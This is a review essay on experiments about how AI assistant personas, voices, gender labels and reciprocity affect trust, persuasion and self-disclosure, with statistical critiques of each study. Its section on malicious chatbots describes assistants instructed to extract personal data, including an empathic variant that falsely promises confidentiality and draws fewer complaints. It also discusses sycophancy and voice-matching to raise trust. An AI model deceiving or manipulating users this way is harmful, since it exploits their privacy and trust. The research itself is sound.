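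In the main experiment, 57 people each went through one of the two conversations. In each conversation, one of the three answers contained an error. Links beside each answer led to pages with the correct information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer. The persona made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the assistant, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted it. But with fewer than 30 people per group, the experiment was likely to detect only a very large effect.

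The researchers report that people checked the source pages more often with the friendly persona. More checking would be useful, since the pages contained the correction, but the evidence for it is thin. Two thirds of the participants clicked no link, and four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each. The researchers fitted a statistical model with 18 coefficients to data from 57 people, and the coefficient for the persona was −71 on a logarithmic scale. Taken literally, this means that the scientific persona reduced checking for some users by a factor of e⁷¹, a number with 31 digits. Such an extreme estimate usually means that the model is too complex for the amount of data.

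*AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) describes a test in which a voice assistant guided experienced operators at a pharmaceutical company through maintenance tasks. The assistant spoke either as a supportive senior colleague or as the machine they were repairing, which gave terse orders in the first person. The operators' ratings of trust, workload and usability did not differ significantly between the two personas.

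Operators did describe the two differently, calling the colleague "friendly" and "calm" and the machine "cold" and even "aggressive". One became so angry with the machine that they started to defy it. Some also expected a machine talking about itself to know more than it did. This complicates expectancy violation theory, because the mechanical role raised expectations that the assistant could not meet.

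At the start of each task, the researchers gave the operators a "secure" password. The assistant then asked them to say it aloud, and nearly all of them did. Vasiliu and Guarese suggest that the operators trusted the assistant because their employer endorsed it. This is plausible, but the operators also knew that the password existed only for the experiment. It would be useful to compare these results with those for an assistant that their employer didn't endorse.

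Neither experiment isolates the effect of authority, because the expert persona also differed in warmth. It was the colder persona in the coffee conversations and the warmer one in the factory. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat tested authority more directly in 2021, with a humanoid robot that tried to change people's answers in a series of tasks. The robot was more persuasive when they presented it as a peer than as an authority. People may resent a machine that claims to be in charge. But this result is only weak evidence about a chatbot that claims to be a doctor, because the chatbot claims expertise rather than control, and people read its text on a screen instead of meeting a robot in person.

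A simpler way to suggest competence is to display what an assistant can do. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a Reddit page with an AI assistant beside a post. The assistant either only summarised the post or also tagged its topic and checked its facts, with or without a short reason for its output. People who saw all three functions noticed that the assistant could do more. After correction for the number of tests, they did not rate it as more intelligent, more human or more trustworthy, and the explanations had no reliable effect.

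As in the experiment with David, the display changed the perception most directly related to it and little else. Perceived intelligence again correlated with every kind of trust. Once the analysis accounted for intelligence, perceived human-likeness correlated reliably only with the belief that the assistant was well-meaning, not with its perceived ability or integrity. This pattern suggests looking first at affective trust for any effect of human cues.

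### Why some experiments find effects and others do not

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. In an experiment with n people in each of two groups, the standard error of Cohen's d is about √(2/n). To reach statistical significance in four experiments out of five, a true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n).

| Experiment | People in each group compared | Smallest effect it would usually detect |
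|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser, one cue | about 628 | d = 0.16 |
| Reddit assistant, number of functions | about 135 | d = 0.34 |
| Flood budget, one cue added to the plain assistant | about 102 | d = 0.39 |
| Imagined inheritance, "Alex" | about 99 | d = 0.40 |
| Bank chatbot, human cues | about 76 | d = 0.45 |
| Health search, persona | about 28 | d = 0.75 |

The financial adviser's friendly style changed perceived human-likeness, the outcome most directly related to it, by d = 0.18. If effects on trust and decisions are no larger, only the first experiment in the table had much chance of detecting them. Small experiments also overestimate the effects they detect. With 100 people per group, a result must reach about d = 0.28 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.15, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it by a factor of nearly two or more. The positive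 results for the two Alexes come from experiments of about this size or smaller.

The effect of style also depends on the outcome measured. The clearest change in behaviour came in the bank experiment, in whether people agreed to a favour. Style made no detectable difference to decisions about the flood budget or answers about coffee, where people had arguments or facts to consider. This fits the idea that social presence makes it harder for people to refuse requests but has little effect on whether they take advice. However, the evidence on favours comes from a single, flawed experiment. The results for the financial adviser Alex point against the idea, but people only said how likely they were to follow its advice.

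Low stakes could explain some of the positive results, because agreeing to make an imaginary investment or fill out a questionnaire that never arrives has no consequences for participants. Human cues made no difference in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' game with real incentives, but that experiment also used a different task and different cues, so we can't tell whether the incentives were responsible. Researchers could test this directly by having the same personas give the same advice to all participants, with half investing real money and half investing imaginary money.

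Bundles of cues tend to produce larger effects than single cues. The bank's Alex combined a name with greetings, small talk and sympathy, and the fully humanlike financial adviser gained about twice as much in perceived human-likeness as the friendly style did on average. A company can test a bundle to find out whether its persona works, but a regulator can't learn from that test which feature to restrict. The effects of separate cues also don't always add up. In the flood experiment, two cues that each reduced persuasion did not clearly reduce it when combined.

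The effect of users' own knowledge is the least certain. In the experiment with David, the link between perceived human-likeness and cognitive trust was about 30% weaker for people who rated their financial knowledge highly than for those who rated it low. This suggests that knowledgeable users pay less attention to how human an adviser seems. But people who claimed more knowledge also trusted the adviser more overall, so their self-ratings may partly measure confidence. In the factory, some of the more experienced operators preferred concise instructions, especially for familiar tasks. The flood experiment removed prior knowledge by using an invented city. This should have made it easier for style to influence decisions, but style had no detectable effect on them.

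None of these experiments randomly varied how much participants knew. Researchers could teach a random half of participants how fund fees and risk work before introducing everyone to David or bot#156, then check whether the persona affects only those who weren't taught.

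## Experiments on voice and on gendered cues

Most assistants in the experiments above communicated by text. A voice adds several human cues, so if such cues make people more trusting or compliant, speech should have more effect than text.

### Speech and text

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an experiment on how hearing a voice affects people's judgments of a simulated language model's answers. The 2,165 participants, all American adults, each asked the system twenty prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same answers on screen, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Participants rated how accurate each answer was and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere.

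The voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate. The published coefficients imply that a typical participant's chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" rose from about 33% to 38%. The voice had no detectable effect on perceived risk, the intention to check answers or ratings of overall trustworthiness.

The statistics for accuracy also look too good. The paper reports an effect 23 times its standard error. But participants differed widely in how generously they rated, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 on the scale of the statistical model. With about 1,080 people per group, the standard error of the coefficient should be roughly

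½ × 1.6 × √(2/1,080) ≈ 0.034.

The paper gives a standard error of 0.004 for accuracy. Its analyses of risk and checking have standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, which fit this calculation, so 0.004 is probably a software error. With the larger, calculated value, the effect is just under three standard errors from zero, so it is probably real but small, at around d = 0.12.

The same experiment varied whether the system introduced its answers with "I" or "the system", which had no overall effect on any measure. When the system used "I", people rated its medication answers as slightly more accurate and its career answers as slightly less accurate. The researchers suggest that participants may have skipped over the repeated opening phrase, whereas the voice lasted for the whole answer.

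Participants could always read the answers, so the experiment can't show what happens when they are only spoken, as on a smart speaker. The difference could be larger there, because listeners can't reread a doubtful sentence or click on a source.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate their view of feminism from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Three groups then talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been retired. The model had instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough with one group and that it had gone too far with another, and had no assigned position with the third. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

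Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model argued for that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for the opposite. The model with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The model had no instructions to persuade anyone.

The trial shows that a spoken conversation with an AI can change opinions, but it doesn't show whether the voice contributed. No group had the same conversation in writing, so the arguments alone could account for the whole effect. The conversations also averaged 1,310 words in just over ten minutes, which would be hard to match by typing, so a fair comparison would have to separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the number of arguments.

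The trial does offer some evidence on conversational style. Frantzi and colleagues used a second AI model to identify sycophancy, which here means flattering users or softening disagreement until it no longer challenges them. The model found it in 98% of conversations without an assigned position and in about 87% of the others. Users of a sycophantic assistant felt better about the conversation and found the assistant more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. The estimate of opinion change is imprecise because few conversations lacked sycophancy. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, which does not rule out an effect as large as that of arguing that feminism had gone too far.

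In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 as a persuader in both text and speech. Beliefs changed more in the text group (32 people) and the speech group (24 people) than in a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. But groups this small would usually reveal a difference between speech and text only if it were about d = 0.76 or larger. The speech group also saw a transcript, so they were reading as well as listening.

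The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an OpenAI survey of more than 3,800 Americans that measured how AI and human speech affected which party they would prefer in a hypothetical vote. The AI's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of human speakers, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with humans. A week later, both AI effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated the model's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as marginally medium. These ratings don't show that text is more persuasive than voice, because the text tests used different topics and compared the model with professional human writers.

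Synthetic voices have since lost some of their disadvantages, at least on first impression. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), listeners rated generic AI voices as slightly more trustworthy than human ones (57.9 against 53.8) and much more dominant (58.1 against 40.4). Listeners rated only how the voices sounded, and the study did not test whether they would follow a voice's advice.

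Data from products and classrooms rarely show whether voice itself has an effect, because users choose whether to speak or type. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) analysed 957 debates between business students and an AI, 48% of them spoken. Most students used both formats at different times, so the spoken and typed debates did not simply come from different people. But a student may choose to speak when they have more time or more to say, so the researchers make no causal claim. A month-long trial of ChatGPT avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, but it concerned emotional support and prolonged use, not persuasion.

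Evidence from human communicators also suggests that the effect of voice may be small. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites large studies of political messages in which video had only a small advantage over text. If speech alone has a similarly small advantage, detecting it would take experiments with thousands of people.

### Voices that resemble the listener's

Unlike a human salesperson's voice, a synthetic voice can change to suit each customer. Similarity attraction theory predicts that people will listen more to an assistant that sounds like them. The marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun tested this for timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and volume. Software can measure timbre by cutting a recording into short slices, measuring how much energy each slice has in different frequency bands, and condensing the result into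 a short list of numbers. The closer two speakers' lists are, the more alike their voices sound.

The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026), a news article, describes Hyun's analysis of more than 7,000 pitches on *Shark Tank*, a television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Entrepreneurs were more persuasive when their timbre was closer to an investor's. Hyun also analysed over 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The backers' voices were unavailable, so Hyun compared each speaker's voice with an average voice, which should resemble more of the backers' voices. Campaigns whose speakers were closer to this average raised more money.

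These speakers were all human, and nobody assigned their voices at random. An entrepreneur who sounds like an investor may also share that investor's age, region or social background. Hyun controlled for gender and pitch, but this doesn't remove the other similarities. On Kickstarter, the measurements may also reflect the microphone and the room, so a voice that measures as unusual could partly be a poor recording, which might put backers off for other reasons.

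Four experiments supplement the field data. Participants listened to advertisements, some with synthetic voices, and placed more trust in speakers whose voices resembled their own. In an earlier version of the research, Hyun's dissertation *A Threat or a Promise?* (2023), vocal similarity increased trust and willingness to accept a recommendation, both for human recommenders and for AI simulations of them. On Kickstarter, timbre mattered less when the site's staff had endorsed a campaign, which suggests that listeners rely on the voice mainly when they have little other information.

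In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun said that the synthetic voices in the experiments were never exact copies of the participants' own. Hyun suspects that a near-perfect copy would seem creepy rather than safe, especially if customers learned that a company had copied their voices on purpose.

An earlier experiment with actual clones, *Digital Lyrebirds* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2024), found no such reversal. People played an investment game with a bot that spoke either in a random voice or in a clone of the player's own voice. In such games, a player hands money to a partner, the sum grows, and the partner decides how much to give back, so the amount handed over measures trust. Players trusted the clone more and, according to a review in Jotwell, a law journal, did so whether or not the researchers told them that their partner was a bot. Unlike the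 *Shark Tank* pitches, this is a randomised comparison with a behavioural outcome.

These studies make it plausible that a company could increase trust by matching its assistant's voice to each user's. This would be closer to manipulation than giving the assistant a human name, because users may not realise that it is imitating the timbre of their voice. None of the studies tested an assistant that gives useful advice over weeks while its voice gradually becomes more like the user's. Timbre may matter less once users have more evidence of the assistant's quality, as it did for campaigns with an endorsement.

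Developers can also clone the voice of someone the user knows. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), the median listener judged that a real recording and a clone came from the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for recordings of two different but similar speakers. A clone can therefore often pass as a particular person, which is why clones appeal to fraudsters.

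A familiar voice may not be enough to give an artificial character the speaker's appeal. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) tested whether people attribute a speaker's personality to an artificial character when they recognize the voice. It found only small effects, limited to certain traits. Users of such a character usually know that it is fictional, whereas a fraudster needs the listener to believe that the real person is speaking.

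### Apparent age and tone

Any voice a developer gives an assistant has some apparent age and mood. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, asked 335 people to imagine shopping with a voice assistant. Each participant heard short reviews of household products in only one type of voice, and rated how likely they were to buy each product and how convincing the voice was.

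The paper concludes that positive and neutral tones are more persuasive, but the design supports a narrower claim. Cheerful voices read only favourable reviews, sad or frustrated voices read only unfavourable ones, and neutral voices read both. A cheerful voice was about as convincing as a neutral one for favourable reviews, but a neutral voice was more convincing than a sad or frustrated one for unfavourable reviews. Some participants found enthusiasm suspicious because it sounded like a sales pitch.

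Age and gender mattered in combination. Participants found middle-aged female voices less convincing than middle-aged male voices (d = 0.40) or younger female voices (d = 0.38). They described the middle-aged male voices as experienced and the younger female voices as soothing, which fits common stereotypes.

These differences had no significant direct effect on purchase decisions. Pias and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which the voice changes how convincing people find it, and that changes what they would buy. As in the experiment with David, the evidence for the second step is only a correlation between participants' own ratings.

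A study of medical advice produced a different ranking. Goodman (2024), in *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, had 77 adults aged 18 to 30 and 73 aged 65 or over consult four assistants about imaginary symptoms. The assistants gave equivalent guidance in younger and older male and female voices. Participants trusted the younger male voice more than the older male voice or the younger female voice, which was one of the two favourites for household products. However, the overall effect of voice on trust and on willingness to follow the advice was small, with no consistent preference for one gender or age. The two studies' rankings could differ because of the topic or the particular voices, since each study used only a few voices.

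Goodman also tested similarity attraction. Sharing the assistant's apparent gender and age did not predict trust, but feeling similar to it did, though this is again only a correlation. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026) tested perceived similarity in personality by giving each of 388 people an introverted and an extroverted voice of the same gender. People tended to see whichever voice they heard first as closer to their own personality, so a developer could not produce this reaction simply by choosing the right voice. The effect came mainly from male participants.

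### Male and female callers

Men and women differ in how they argue as well as how they sound, so comparing human speakers can't isolate the effect of the voice. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a study from Brigham Young University, addressed this problem by using AI callers. In the study, 4,300 people each had a live phone conversation with an AI that tried to change their view on a political topic. Every caller used the same prompt, and the researchers randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice.

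Male and female voices were equally persuasive on average. But female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not. For example, if listeners expect women to favour welfare spending and men to favour military spending, a female voice would lose some influence when arguing for a larger army, but a male voice would not lose any when arguing for more generous welfare.

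Both findings can be true at once. With about 2,150 people per voice, the experiment would usually detect an average difference of

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/2,150) ≈ 0.085.

If half the calls involved positions that clash with the stereotype, a penalty of d = 0.15 in those calls would lower the average for female voices by only 0.075. The experiment could easily miss a gap of that size.

The result partly supports role congruity theory. The effect of gender depended on the topic, but the theory in its simplest form also predicts a penalty for men who go against stereotype. The experiment was about fifty times the size of Jones and Zellou's, which found no reliable interaction. But the finding depends on which positions the researchers classed as conflicting with stereotypes, and other researchers might class them differently.

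Conversations can differ even when the AI is given the same prompt. A listener who interrupts a female voice more often, or challenges it more sharply, will get different replies. The measured penalty therefore includes both the listener's reaction to the voice and any resulting change in the conversation. A company choosing a voice needs to know this total effect, but a psychologist can't tell from it whether listeners discounted the arguments or heard different ones.

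*Gendered Science Communication*, a smaller study of 645 people for a student thesis, also found that male and female speakers were about equally effective at changing beliefs about climate change, whatever their pitch. So far, there is little reason to think that giving an assistant a male or female voice makes it more persuasive in general. BYU has begun a pilot study of voices that differ in race and accent as well as gender, where other stereotypes could produce similar patterns.

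### Cooperating with a gendered AI

A gender label can also affect how people treat an assistant. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the UK play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The labels consisted of an icon and a line of text, with no voice.

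Each player chooses between cooperating and defecting without knowing the other's choice. The amounts below are example payoffs for such a game.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | £3 each | You get £0, partner gets £5 |
| You defect | You get £5, partner gets £0 | £1 each |

You earn more by defecting whatever your partner does (£5 instead of £3 if they cooperate, £1 instead of nothing if they defect). But if both players defect, they get £1 each, when they could have had £3 each by cooperating.

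The researchers also asked participants to predict their partner's choice, because a player may defect either to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate or out of distrust, expecting the partner to defect.

People cooperated with partners labelled as AI almost as often as with those labelled as human (47.8% and 50.7%, a difference that chance could explain). When people defected, they did so to exploit their partner in 41.1% of cases with AI partners and 29.9% with human partners. Across all games, people exploited AI partners about 21% of the time and human partners about 15%.

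The gender labels had similar effects on cooperation with humans and with AI.

| Partner's gender label | Cooperation with humans | Cooperation with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |

Cooperation with an AI was about 15 percentage points higher when it was labelled female than when it was labelled male. The gap between human and AI partners was statistically significant only for female partners (p = .038), and this result is weak evidence because it was one of four such comparisons.

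Bazazi and colleagues emphasise that people who defected against female partners were much more likely to be exploiting them than people who defected against male partners. Exploitation made up 48.6% of defections against female partners and 18.4% of those against male partners. These percentages exclude people who cooperated. Multiplying them by the published defection rates gives exploitation's share of all games, with human and AI partners combined.

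| Partner's gender label | Cooperated | Exploited the partner | Defected out of distrust | Expected the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 59% | 20% | 21% | 73% |
| Non-binary | 50% | 22% | 28% | 66% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49% | 19% | 32% | 61% |
| Male | 40% | 11% | 49% | 40% |

Players expected 73% of female partners to cooperate, but only 40% of male partners. When they expected cooperation, they exploited their partner about 28% of the time, whether the partner was labelled female (20 out of 73) or male (11 out of 40). This suggests that players exploited women more often mainly because they more often expected women to cooperate, not because they were more willing to exploit them.

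The paper is less clear about whether participants distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans. According to the abstract they did, but in the results section, participants cited distrust most often as their reason for defecting against male-labelled humans. The general finding that participants distrusted male partners more than female ones doesn't depend on this comparison.

These results show how people treat an AI that asks for nothing and gives no advice, so the 55% cooperation rate is weak evidence of whether people would follow a female-labelled assistant's recommendation. Cooperation does require some trust, since a cooperator loses out if the partner defects, but a user could expect an assistant to be kind and still think it incompetent. Participants also played single rounds with each partner, whereas people who use an assistant every day can learn how it behaves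 and stop relying on its label.

### Gender-neutral voices

One response to these findings is to give assistants voices that sound neither male nor female. Listeners would then have less basis for penalising a voice that argues against a stereotype. Bazazi and colleagues also worry that exploiting gendered machines could reinforce habits that affect how people treat each other. Their experiment didn't test for this effect, but if it exists, neutral voices might reduce it.

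This works only if listeners hear the voice as neutral. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes the search for such a voice. Researchers narrowed four candidates to two, then asked people to rate the gender of each voice and name it. One voice leaned slightly masculine and the other slightly feminine. The researchers chose the masculine-leaning voice, which 66.7% of listeners gave a gender-ambiguous name, compared with 62.5% for the feminine-leaning one.

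Even after this selection, a third of listeners gave the winning voice a name that suggested a gender. The finalists were also very close. The reported statistics imply 240 listeners for five voices, or 48 per voice if the groups were equal, so the difference in names would be only two people. A developer who wanted a neutral voice for millions of users would need a larger test, preferably in several languages, since pitch and names have different associations in each.

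Users can also perceive an assistant without a voice as male or female. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people usually perceived ChatGPT as male, but saw it as female when the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support. If the task itself suggests a gender, a gender-ambiguous voice may not remove the stereotype.

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is the closest test of how gender-neutral labels affect behaviour. People cooperated with the non-binary and no-gender AI partners less than with the female one and more than with the male one. Across human and AI partners, they exploited non-binary and no-gender partners about as often as female ones. Neutral labels therefore drew less distrust than male labels, but did not reduce exploitation below the level female partners faced. However, a label such as "does not identify with a gender" still draws attention to gender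 and describes the AI in terms normally used for humans. People might treat an AI differently if its label never mentioned gender.

The most useful experiment on persuasion would add a gender-ambiguous voice to BYU's telephone calls. If role congruity explains the penalty, the ambiguous voice should persuade people equally well whether or not its position fits a stereotype. If listeners assign the voice a gender, the penalty should reappear among those who hear it as a woman's.

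## Experiments on what people reveal about themselves

The experiments described so far measured what people thought of an assistant or whether they followed its suggestions. An assistant can also get people to talk about themselves.

### Four chatbots and a form

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to one of four kinds of chatbot. Participants could chat about anything and learned the purpose of the experiment only afterwards.

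| Chatbot | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted and answered questions, with no instruction to collect data |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation |
| Help-first | Dealt with the user's request, then asked for personal information |
| Empathic | Did the same as the help-first chatbot, but also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality |

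About 125 people used each kind. A separate language model then searched the conversations for 103 types of personal information, and its results agreed well with a human coder's.

The direct and help-first chatbots collected the most personal information, with no significant difference between them. The empathic chatbot collected less than either, but much more than the ordinary one, most of whose users revealed almost nothing. The researchers had expected the help-first chatbot to collect the most, because people often trade privacy for a benefit. But the direct chatbot also dealt with users' requests in 54% of its conversations, without being instructed to, which made the two hard to tell apart.

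The ordinary chatbot seldom asked for personal information, so its low total mostly shows that people don't volunteer much. The other three asked about equally often, so comparing them better shows how the manner of asking affects disclosure. Sympathy and stories did not lead people to reveal more than blunt questions did.

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 12 of them (24%) filled in anything, compared with 97.5% of people who disclosed something to the help-first chatbot and 93% to the empathic one, when both ran on the largest language model. These were among the most successful versions, and people could skip the form with one click, whereas a chatbot could ask again. People also reveal facts when they explain a problem. The form's open question drew answers like "I like country music", but one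 participant who wanted honeymoon advice told the empathic chatbot that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother opposed the marriage.

The paper also contrasts the share of the chatbots' questions that people answered (over 80%) with the share of people who completed the whole form (6%). These figures aren't comparable, because a person who left one field blank would score over 90% on the first measure but count as a failure on the second.

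### Why the empathic chatbot is the hardest to notice

Participants found the direct and help-first chatbots intrusive. They expressed discomfort in about 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% with the help-first one, and one person felt "interrogated". The chatbots' questions often seemed unrelated to the topic. A participant who wanted advice on changing jobs was annoyed when the help-first chatbot asked for their name and age instead of their skills.

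The empathic chatbot tied its questions to what the user had just said, so each one seemed to have a reason. People rated its questions and the ordinary chatbot's about equally relevant and justified, and trusted the two chatbots about equally. With 125 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about d = 0.35, so these results don't establish that the two were equal.

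Zhan and colleagues also confirmed fewer cases of false information with the empathic and ordinary chatbots than with the direct and help-first ones. They sampled both participants who said they had given false information and participants who said they had not, then compared their conversations with their profiles on the recruitment website. Of the 40 cases they confirmed, 16 involved the direct chatbot, 17 the help-first one, 4 the empathic one and 3 the ordinary one.

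Which chatbot is most effective therefore depends on the goal. The direct and help-first chatbots win on the number of details per conversation. But someone stealing data wants details that are true, and wants to keep collecting them. Suppose an app store removes a chatbot after ten complaints, and everyone who feels uncomfortable complains. The direct chatbot would reach about

10 / 0.34 ≈ 30 users

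before its removal. No participant reported discomfort with the empathic chatbot, although a few called its stories inauthentic or unnecessary. Even if 3% of its users complained, it would reach about 330 people, so it could collect a tenth as much from each and still match the direct chatbot's total.

The totals are a poor measure of how much harm the disclosures could do, because they count a hobby the same as an income. Participants disclosed their age, hobbies and country most often, and health conditions and income less often. The experiment also can't show which part of the empathic chatbot's behaviour made people more honest. Participants complained about the stories but not about the supportive tone, which suggests the stories were the weaker part. The promise of confidentiality may have mattered too. It would be a lie if it came from a chatbot built to harvest data, which makes this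 case much easier to classify as manipulation than a friendly name.

The largest of the three language models collected more personal information than the two smaller ones without lowering trust, although people more often felt that it asked for too much. One of the smaller models tended to stop asking after two or three exchanges. If larger models collect more because they follow instructions better, newer models will probably collect even more.

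### Reciprocity with and without a persona

An assistant can tell a story to get one in return, even without a humanlike persona. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that reciprocity and the order of the questions affected whether consumers revealed intimate information to a computer. The study was done long before computers could hold a convincing conversation.

A persona may still make the technique work better by giving the assistant a life story to talk about. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who wanted to discuss worries about work. One group talked to a plain assistant, and another to an assistant that made brief, generic remarks such as "I've felt that too". For the third group, the system first asked about each person's worry, then invented five characters who had been through something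 similar, and the person picked one to talk to. A computer science student worried about finding a job might be offered a young AI researcher who had struggled to enter the field.

Among the 170 people in the analysis, the generic remarks did little for rapport, but the matched character improved it, especially the sense that the conversation was personally relevant. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that participants who chose their character, which the other two groups could not do, may have liked it partly because they chose it.

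The matched character also seemed to draw people out. After it revealed something personal in depth, the user's next message did the same 62% of the time, compared with 25% after its other messages. Generic remarks made no such difference (43% and 45%). But these figures don't show that users of the matched character revealed more overall. Users of the plain assistant, which never confided anything in depth, still opened up in 38% of their replies. If the character confides in a share q of its messages, its users open up more often than that only when

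0.62q + 0.25(1 − q) > 0.38, or q > 0.35.

So the character would have to tell personal stories in more than a third of its messages to do better than an assistant that tells none. The link between its stories and users' replies may also arise partly because a language model is more likely to tell a personal story when the user is already talking about personal matters.

People don't always reciprocate when a machine talks about itself. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), Pineda, Mishra and colleagues had 50 people sort pipe fittings beside an industrial robot arm that made small talk. For half of them, the arm often mentioned invented past experiences. People disclosed more to the arm that said less about itself, and felt that they worked better with it. They may have found it odd for an industrial arm to have memories. If so, reciprocity depends on whether the disclosures suit the speaker.

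The result is uncertain because the researchers had only 25 people in each group and selected their statistical models step by step from many candidate variables. The paper is also unclear about who reacted this way. According to the abstract, the effect was stronger among people who had worked with robots before, but the published coefficients for self-rated disclosure imply the opposite, with experienced people disclosing more to the more talkative version.

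Reciprocity may also explain why participants in Kleinert's experiment felt closer to an AI they believed was human than to human partners. The AI revealed more about "itself" than the human partners did, and *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections*, in The Debrief, reports that participants revealed more in return. However, the experiment did not randomly vary how much the AI revealed.

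### Pictures, introductions and listening

Some experiments changed only the chatbot's presentation. In one described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a chatbot asked 178 people questions of varying sensitivity. Its picture was a stylised photo of a woman, a robot or a plain filled circle. People gave broader and deeper answers to the chatbot with the woman's picture, so a human appearance can increase disclosure even when the chatbot confides nothing in return.

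Introducing a chatbot as human can also lead people to reveal more, as Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*. Guy Laban told Dolan that almost all of the participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. The introduction and the name seem to have worked as persona cues rather than by deceiving people. The experiment had only 22 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

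Signs of attention had less effect in *A Robot That Listens* (2025). People thought a robot listened better when it reacted to what they said, but differences in disclosure between the three groups were not significant. A separate test for a rising trend in disclosure was only just significant for information and feelings, and not significant for thoughts.

People may confide in an assistant even if it doesn't seem human. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. Most did not believe that it shared their feelings or cared about them. They still told it highly sensitive things because its replies addressed their situation in detail and gave useful help. So few interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that people would still have a major reason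 to confide in assistants without human names or faces.

### Spoken and typed answers

People may also reveal more when they speak instead of typing. Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, compared 252 AI-led interviews in which people answered by voice, by text or by whichever they preferred. Those who spoke used 236% more words than those who typed but covered only 28% more themes, so they used about 2.6 times as many words per theme.

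The groups reported about the same willingness to open up. Speaking may therefore lead people to reveal more without feeling more forthcoming, simply because it takes less effort than typing. But themes aren't necessarily personal, so the extra material isn't all self-disclosure. Most participants (55%) preferred text, citing comfort and privacy. Some of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed also avoided voice because they feared saying too much.

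Speech also leaves less time to edit an answer. In an experiment with 155 people, Grau, Zierau and Blohm (2026, *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure*) found that those who spoke gave less flattering reports of their good health habits than those who typed. The difference for bad habits was not significant. If people exaggerate their good habits when they type, a voice interface could collect more accurate data as well as more of it.

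### Confiding in a machine

In other experiments, people were more willing to disclose things to a machine than to a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had an animated woman on a screen interview people about their mental health. She nodded, smiled and expressed sympathy. They told some participants that she was fully automated, and others that a person in the next room was controlling her and could see and hear the participant. They also varied whether a person was actually controlling her, independently of what they told participants.

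People who thought the interviewer was automated were less afraid of being judged (16.5 versus 18.6 on the questionnaire) and made less effort to look good. Who actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either measure. The reported effect on fear is d = 0.75, but this seems to be an error. The published standard errors, with about 67 people in each group, imply a standard deviation of about 5.4, so the effect is roughly 0.4 (2.1 / 5.4).

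These scores come from questionnaires and don't measure how much people revealed. The journal version of the study, which the USC Institute for Creative Technologies summarises, adds observations of participants' behaviour that are consistent with the scores. Everyone met the same face and voice, so the experiment didn't compare a humanlike interviewer with a mechanical one. It shows that people feel freer when they believe no human is listening, even if the machine looks and acts like a person.

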